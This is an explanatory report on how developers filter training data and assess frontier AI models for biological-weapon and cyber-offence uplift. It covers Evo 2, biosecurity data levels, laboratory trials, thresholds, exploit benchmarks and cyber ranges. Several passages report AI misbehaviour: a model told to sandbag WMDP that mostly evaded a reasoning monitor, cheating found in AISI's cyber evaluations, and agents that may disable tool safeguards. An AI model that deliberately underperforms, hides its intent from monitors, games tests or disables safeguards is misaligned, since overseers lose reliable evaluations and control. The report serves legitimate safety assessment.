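Large developers already do some filtering. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, and O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements about filtering harmful content from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of these companies gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot assess the filtering, and it is hard to give developers much credit for it. "Harmful content" can also mean abusive text, so a company that says it filters such content may not have removed anything about weapons.

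Makers of specialised biology models have been more open. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out of the training data every virus that infects eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They then confirmed that the model was bad at predicting the genomes of these viruses. Its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

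Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) also reports that in red-teaming, the model's output was "effectively random" when it was prompted to produce proteins from disease-causing viruses. The researchers kept viruses that infect only bacteria in the training data, since these could become treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. When they trained Evo 2 further on such viruses and used it to design new ones, 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Sorting viruses by what they infect is much easier than judging whether a web page is dangerous.

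Evo 2 has no unfiltered counterpart, so nobody can say exactly how much capability the exclusion removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect of filtering on protein models by training matched pairs, one filtered and one unfiltered, with up to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

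Results varied widely around the average. One family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's loss in predicting viral sequences. In tests on mutations, it was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. Training on the excluded sequences restored performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model. This is a serious weakness because specialised models are typically small and open-weight.

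### Restricting the data itself

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on the models or on the data that could restore the missing knowledge. One of their results suggests that controlling the data could help. When they removed only certain virus families from the training data, the model got worse mostly on those families and learned little about them from the others. Someone without the removed data would therefore have trouble restoring that knowledge.

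*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering.

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to anyone |
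| BDL-1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses cross between species, persist or avoid detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approved uses in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance, also in a secure environment |

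At the top two levels, scientists would send their programs to a secure computer system that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The OpenSAFELY system in England already handles health records this way. Training a large AI model inside such a system would need far more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Unlike the American funding policy of July 2026, the rules would also bind private laboratories. The government would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, to avoid slowing the response.

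The proposal covers only newly created data, which limits its effect for now because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, most of the data someone would need to retrain a protein model is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on an uncertain assumption, that the most worrying abilities depend on laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Some models predict what a virus does from sequences alone, and if larger models do the same, the levels will need redrawing.

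Other countries would have to adopt similar rules. Even then, a government or company could train on data it had collected itself. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model might learn from a closed dataset. Still, producing new biological data takes money and expertise, so controls are more likely to work here than with most kinds of information.

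### What filtering doesn't stop

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit-breaking resisted this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no defence held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model further.

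O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that relies on a search tool offers limited uplift, since a person could use the same tool. An expert might gain little from such a model, but a novice may need it to explain the papers the search finds.

The tests are a bigger problem for judging how well filtering works. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Both of Anthropic's models scored well below that on the company's own selection of WMDP questions, so they evidently weren't using this shortcut, but a stronger model might. Even without such shortcuts, a multiple-choice question can't show whether a model could guide someone through an experiment that keeps failing.

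A capable model might also infer information that was left out of its training data. In one small example, Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, and it got better at viral ones too. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, which also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Nobody has settled whether a frontier model could rebuild hazardous biology from the harmless biology around it, but the possibility is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities even after careful filtering.

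Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model withholds it from legitimate scientists as well as attackers. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by teaching the missing subject to the filtered one, instead of training it from scratch.

Roland and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, developed a cheaper way to make several versions of a model. They added small modules to the main network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. During training, text on one of these subjects always updates its own module and only sometimes updates the main network. Switching off a module gives roughly the same result as filtering that subject out of the training data. One training run produced five versions, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered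 models.

The modules also worked better than filtering when labelling was poor. With half the labels missing, the filtered models predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, so the method still left considerable knowledge of those subjects in the model. It would also make a developer's training considerably more complex.

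*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and leaves the knowledge in the model. It trains the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker is present, which the company's servers can add and users can't. This method is closer to refusal than to filtering. It loses no scientific knowledge, but anyone who gets around the marker can get the hazardous knowledge.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

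O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Much hazardous biology consists of such facts. Filtering works less well for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

Cyber-offence depends more on skill than on specific knowledge. Models develop that skill through ordinary programming and practice in post-training, so removing every article about hacking from the training data would leave most of it intact. For example, no training text describes a zero-day that nobody has found yet, so a model would need skill to find it.

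Roland and colleagues did separate cybersecurity from the rest of their model, but they trained the module on research papers and tested how well the model predicted similar text, not whether it could break into computer systems. They also warn that when a hazardous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. In cybersecurity, a developer would have to filter out so much code that the model would no longer be good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

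## How do developers judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon?

Filtering rarely removes everything hazardous, so developers still have to judge whether a finished model has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous. They can't test this directly, because that would mean helping someone build a weapon. Instead, they estimate uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with a search engine and textbooks. Most of the evidence comes from written tests and comparisons with experts, which are fairly quick. Planning exercises take more effort, and trials in which beginners do harmless laboratory work take months.

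### Thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for helping a novice make a known kind of weapon and another for helping experts make a new one. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives their June 2026 wording. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted users with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI uses its High and Critical levels, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how they apply to biology. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single level, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

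| Developer | Help to a novice | Help to an expert or a well-funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind |
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without human intervention |
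| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

A safeguard that stops a novice may not stop a state. Blocking dangerous requests is useful against someone who can only reach the model through a chat window. But Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of being able to use Mythos 5's biology skills without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's parameters.

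In June Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and rated it High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### What written tests measure

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in 2025. Its questions describe laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the model has to identify the problem. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. A guess therefore has at most about a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

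SecureBio gave questions to 36 virology experts, who scored 22.1% on average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model at the time did better than 94% of the experts, even on questions from their own specialities. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra have since scored higher, at about 56% each.

These scores show that the models know a great deal about troubleshooting, but the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another new model, notes that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The developers used only the 107 questions that need no images, so Beam's score isn't comparable with the others.

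Refusals make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra with its safety training in place, then calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63% at first and 90% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

Astra passed three of OpenAI's four tests for High, though OpenAI says two of these may now be too easy to be useful. It failed the fourth, which involves finding errors in published laboratory procedures, scoring at most 45% against a threshold of 54% based on strong human experts. Anthropic avoids most of the problem of models refusing test questions by testing a version of its model without safety training, although that version still sometimes considered refusing or holding back.

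Tests can also underestimate a model's ability if the model deliberately does badly. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, the benchmark that researchers use to check filtering, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

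### What people can do with a model

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley studied people using models rather than testing the models alone. They gave 57 biology novices difficult computer-based problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition participants could use several leading models, and in the other they had only the internet. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions, while the other 47 were each assigned to one.

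Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the test sets also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices could have got more out of the models than they did.

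Planning exercises are closer to a real project because a team has to produce a complete plan. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the general microbiologists' teams outscored all three plant-disease specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

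Expert graders estimated that comparable plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 abilities. The evidence comes from only six teams, and nobody tested whether their plans would work. All six teams used the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measured difference.

A second exercise had more mixed results. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, used a version of the model without safeguards to plan catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, with the least for acquisition and production. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

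### The laboratory trial

None of these exercises required anyone to do an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in which people did laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped fund the trial. It was meant to find out whether models' high test scores translate into practical help for beginners in a physical laboratory.

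The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions, so they had to find out what to do and which supplies to use. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

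The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. But only nine people succeeded, so the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It could easily have missed an effect that would matter to a developer.

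The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't distinguish between a small effect and none.

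### Why did the models help so much less in the laboratory?

In the two studies of novices, accuracy quadrupled on the computer tasks but success in the laboratory barely changed. These results are hard to reconcile at first, because both studies used models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

One likely reason is that experts write the test questions, describing the problem in the right terms and including the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

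Text is also a poor way to teach some things, such as how to keep equipment sterile or what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the DNA-assembly task for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle.

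However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the correct pieces and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). This comparison is still imperfect, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

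Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so the original result is a weak guide to what newer models could do. But this finding is also a computer-based result, and only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory.

### How much protection do skill and materials give?

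Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons often see tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down, as the main barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that past weapons programmes struggled even when they had money, staff and written instructions, because they lacked experienced people who could work together. If she is right, a model that explains procedures well removes only a small part of the difficulty.

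In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, all at SecureBio, reply that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but that learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

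The Active Site trial supports part of each position. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even though the tasks were simplified and the laboratory was well equipped. Basic skills seem easier to acquire than the sceptics suggest, but combining them remains hard. The main question is how much of that combined skill the easiest dangerous project would need, and researchers can't publish a detailed answer without helping an attacker.

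The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials, because the organisers supplied everything. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though one that is "not absolute". Anthropic's planning teams also got the least help with obtaining materials, which is one argument for controlling materials as well as models.

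Quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. But in a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). The survey measures how worried these experts are, not how likely an attack is.

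### The virus-shell test and help for experts

Trained scientists have the skills that novices lack, so for these users developers test whether a model can contribute to the research itself. One of Anthropic's tests involves a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Scientists modify the virus's outer shell to improve the therapy, but many modifications stop the shell from assembling.

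Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished shell sequences, and each model had to predict which would assemble properly. Each model got no examples with known answers and could submit only once. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos-class models, using only their own biological reasoning, outperformed protein language models, which are trained specifically on protein sequences. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task.

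The result is impressive but narrow. Whether a shell assembles is the simplest property to predict in this setting, and the comparison was with a basic use of one specialised model and involved no human experts. Anthropic's less capable models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also beaten that model. Mythos 5 stood out for its judgement. When the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data from a related virus, the older models got worse and Mythos 5 did not.

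Anthropic cited the shell test when it widened its biology restrictions that month. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons. With Fable 5, it began sending most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, because models had become better at real scientific tasks and it was concerned about well-resourced actors using them for very risky research.

Later evidence gave some support to the concern about such actors. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. Two involved attempts to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" regularly got around its access controls, not as a sign of an imminent attack.

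The shell test alone would be weak grounds for restricting most of biology, and Anthropic didn't really claim otherwise. It acknowledged that the restrictions were broader than it wanted and said it had accepted this to release Fable 5 sooner.

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 was also close. The main evidence against was that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and often continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory. It still thought the model could speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon.

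OpenAI's testers found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading pandemic scientists used a version without safeguards to look for new threats, and concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively (system card, quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). They deliberately used simple, open-ended prompts, so a skilled user might have got more out of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump in biological capability.

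### AI agents that use biological tools

Testing a general model alone may miss what it can do with specialised software. Protein-design programs and DNA models such as Evo 2 usually require someone who can prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. AI agents can increasingly do this for the user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes the danger that agents could let less skilled people use existing tools from the danger that they could help experts design something worse than they could before.

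Agents could also make data filtering less effective. Restoring what a developer removed from a biology model requires the skill to retrain it, which an agent might supply. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing whether agents can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, as well as whether they can operate one. It warns that safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

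So far, agents seem capable but unreliable at this work. In SecureBio's tests, they could use protein-design tools but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a long series of steps (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*).

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added a simulation in which the model had to run weeks of work on harmless organisms in an advanced automated laboratory and recover from its own mistakes. According to Turner, OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying. Such tests matter for the argument about tacit knowledge because a person who can send work to an automated laboratory needs much less manual skill, though they would still need access to one.

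### Adding safeguards without proof

Because the evidence is this uncertain, developers have mostly chosen to add safeguards once they can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic did this first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include classifiers that block requests related to biological weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not confirmed that Opus 4 crossed its threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and this contributed to the decision.

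OpenAI followed two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It did the same with GPT-5, and more than a year later still described Astra's High rating as precautionary. It applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity when it first announced that Astra might be Critical.

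The argument for adding safeguards before a model is proven dangerous is that proof would come too late. The clearest proof would be an attack, and even a harmless trial is slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then the leading developers had released newer models. If a developer waited for such results before adding safeguards, every model would be in public use for months without any safeguards.

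The main objection is that a developer can almost never rule out that a model could help make a biological weapon, so a rating tends to stay once applied. Anthropic says it would now classify a model as strong as Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The largest laboratory trial so far found no significant effect, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lowered its rating. That was reasonable, because the trial had limited ability to detect an effect and tested old models. But the restrictions also hinder legitimate biologists, who cannot know what evidence would be enough to lift them. OpenAI says only that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

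Developers also don't apply the rule consistently. Anthropic cites doubt about whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold as a reason to treat it as having done so. It was also in doubt about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it concluded that the model had not, then restricted access to its biology skills anyway. The safeguards Anthropic puts on a model are therefore a better guide to how dangerous it thinks the model is than the formal rating.

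## How do developers judge whether a model is dangerous for cyber-offence?

Developers can test most of a cyberattack directly. They can give the model a copy of real software or a simulated company network, let it attack, and automatically check whether it got in. This makes the evidence on cyber-offence much firmer than the evidence on biology, because nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The main weakness is that the tests usually have no defenders, so developers learn little about what happens when someone notices the attack and responds.

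### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. For Critical, a model has to meet one of two conditions, which OpenAI set out again when it gave Astra that rating in September 2026:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
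- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

An exploit is a working attack on a flaw, and a hardened system is one its owners have made difficult to break into. OpenAI doesn't specify in these conditions how many systems count as "many" or how much hardening is enough, so it has a lot of room for judgement.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a single cyber level, which a model reached if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The April 2026 version still includes cyberattacks as one of three kinds of misuse.

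Anthropic's May 2025 policy set no formal cyber threshold. It only listed the ability to automate or greatly enhance sophisticated, destructive attacks as something the company should investigate. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth since then. As in biology, Anthropic's restrictions on individual models, such as Mythos Preview, are probably a better guide to its concerns than the policy.

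In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had built for programming, became the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra reached Critical seven months later.

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios covering the kind of attacker, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then identify where AI would make a significant difference. Most public tests cover only the break-in, although an attacker also has to stay unnoticed and turn the access into money or damage.

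### Tests that use known flaws

The simplest tests use flaws that maintainers have already fixed. The model gets an old version of a program and a description of the flaw, and has to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the main tests of this kind. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws, and the model succeeds if it makes the program crash. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the part of a browser that runs websites' code. For full marks, the model has to run its own code while the standard protections are on. ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, also requires the model to run its own code, but with those protections off.

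Tests that give a model a known flaw to exploit resemble attacks on people who haven't installed a fix, like the victims of WannaCry. They are much less informative about zero-day attacks, because the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to work from. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the software flaws in its tasks can be exploited in the required way, yet OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) by July. Either the estimate was too low or some of the solutions were shortcuts. Shortcuts are quite possible, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the same month that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

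### Was Mythos Preview a real leap?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

One index of models' ability to exploit flaws combined about fifteen benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend.

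Epoch AI also explained why the two models had looked so similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations. Several benchmarks were also too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. No public benchmark was still hard enough to measure how well models find them, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use of its models for this work, and more searching will find more flaws even if the model hasn't improved.

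The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, so a test on one heavily checked program is weak evidence either way.

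Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This saves experts a lot of checking.

Early users of Mythos-like models still had to direct them and check their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But one person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more than earlier models with a weaker prompt. If so, less skilled attackers could get useful results from Mythos, even if experts could find the same vulnerabilities with older models.

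### Astra and the contamination problem

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. This score is hard to trust because the benchmark tests publicly known flaws, and people have published descriptions, fixes and sometimes working attacks for them. If the training data included this material, the model might have remembered part of a solution instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination.

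Because models might have learned about older flaws from published descriptions, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same browser component, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days, which it can't have learned from published descriptions, and used them in an attack.

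The newer flaws make memorisation a much less likely explanation, but there are only 20 of them, all from one piece of software. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give Astra's training-data cutoff, so outsiders can't fully rule out contamination. The results are for Astra with the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives approved defenders, so ordinary users should not expect the same performance.

### Tests on real software

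OpenAI also had experts lead tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into complete attacks. In the browser test, it ran commands on the underlying computer, and in the operating system test, it went from an ordinary account to full control of the system.

These tests are much closer to what an attacker would do, but they are slow, and outsiders can't repeat them because OpenAI has to withhold the details until the maintainers have fixed the flaws. OpenAI also didn't say how much the experts helped, although the condition on zero-days requires a model to work without human intervention.

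*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, describes a larger comparison using 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. The comparison is still useful because both models faced the same challenges. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. This is better evidence of progress in finding flaws than Epoch AI had for Mythos Preview, where more searching could explain the rise.

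Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it also reported that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating, since both conditions for that rating mention hardened systems, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Even so, OpenAI's announcement described success against only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, which may not count as the "many" that one of the conditions requires. Rating Astra Critical was sensible, but the published evidence for that condition was thinner than its wording suggests.

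### Simulated company networks

Breaking into one program is only part of most attacks. To test whether a model can do the rest, developers and governments build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. The model gets a goal, such as taking control of a particular system, and has to plan a route, carry out the steps and recover from its mistakes.

The scoring method greatly affects the results. OpenAI has 15 cyber ranges of its own and reports whether a model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 (1 − 0.8¹⁶). This is a fair measure for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target, but less so for one on a live network, where each failed attempt is another chance to get caught.

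AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with a planted route of 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. According to AISI, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in the April test, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 also scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest single tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

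*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The 1 December results came from a much harder range called Zero Energy.

| Model | Range | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
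| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI acknowledged that the earlier ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alerts. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI therefore couldn't determine in April whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

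AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. For the February estimate, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. A determined attacker could use far more, and AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears.

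### The Zero Energy result

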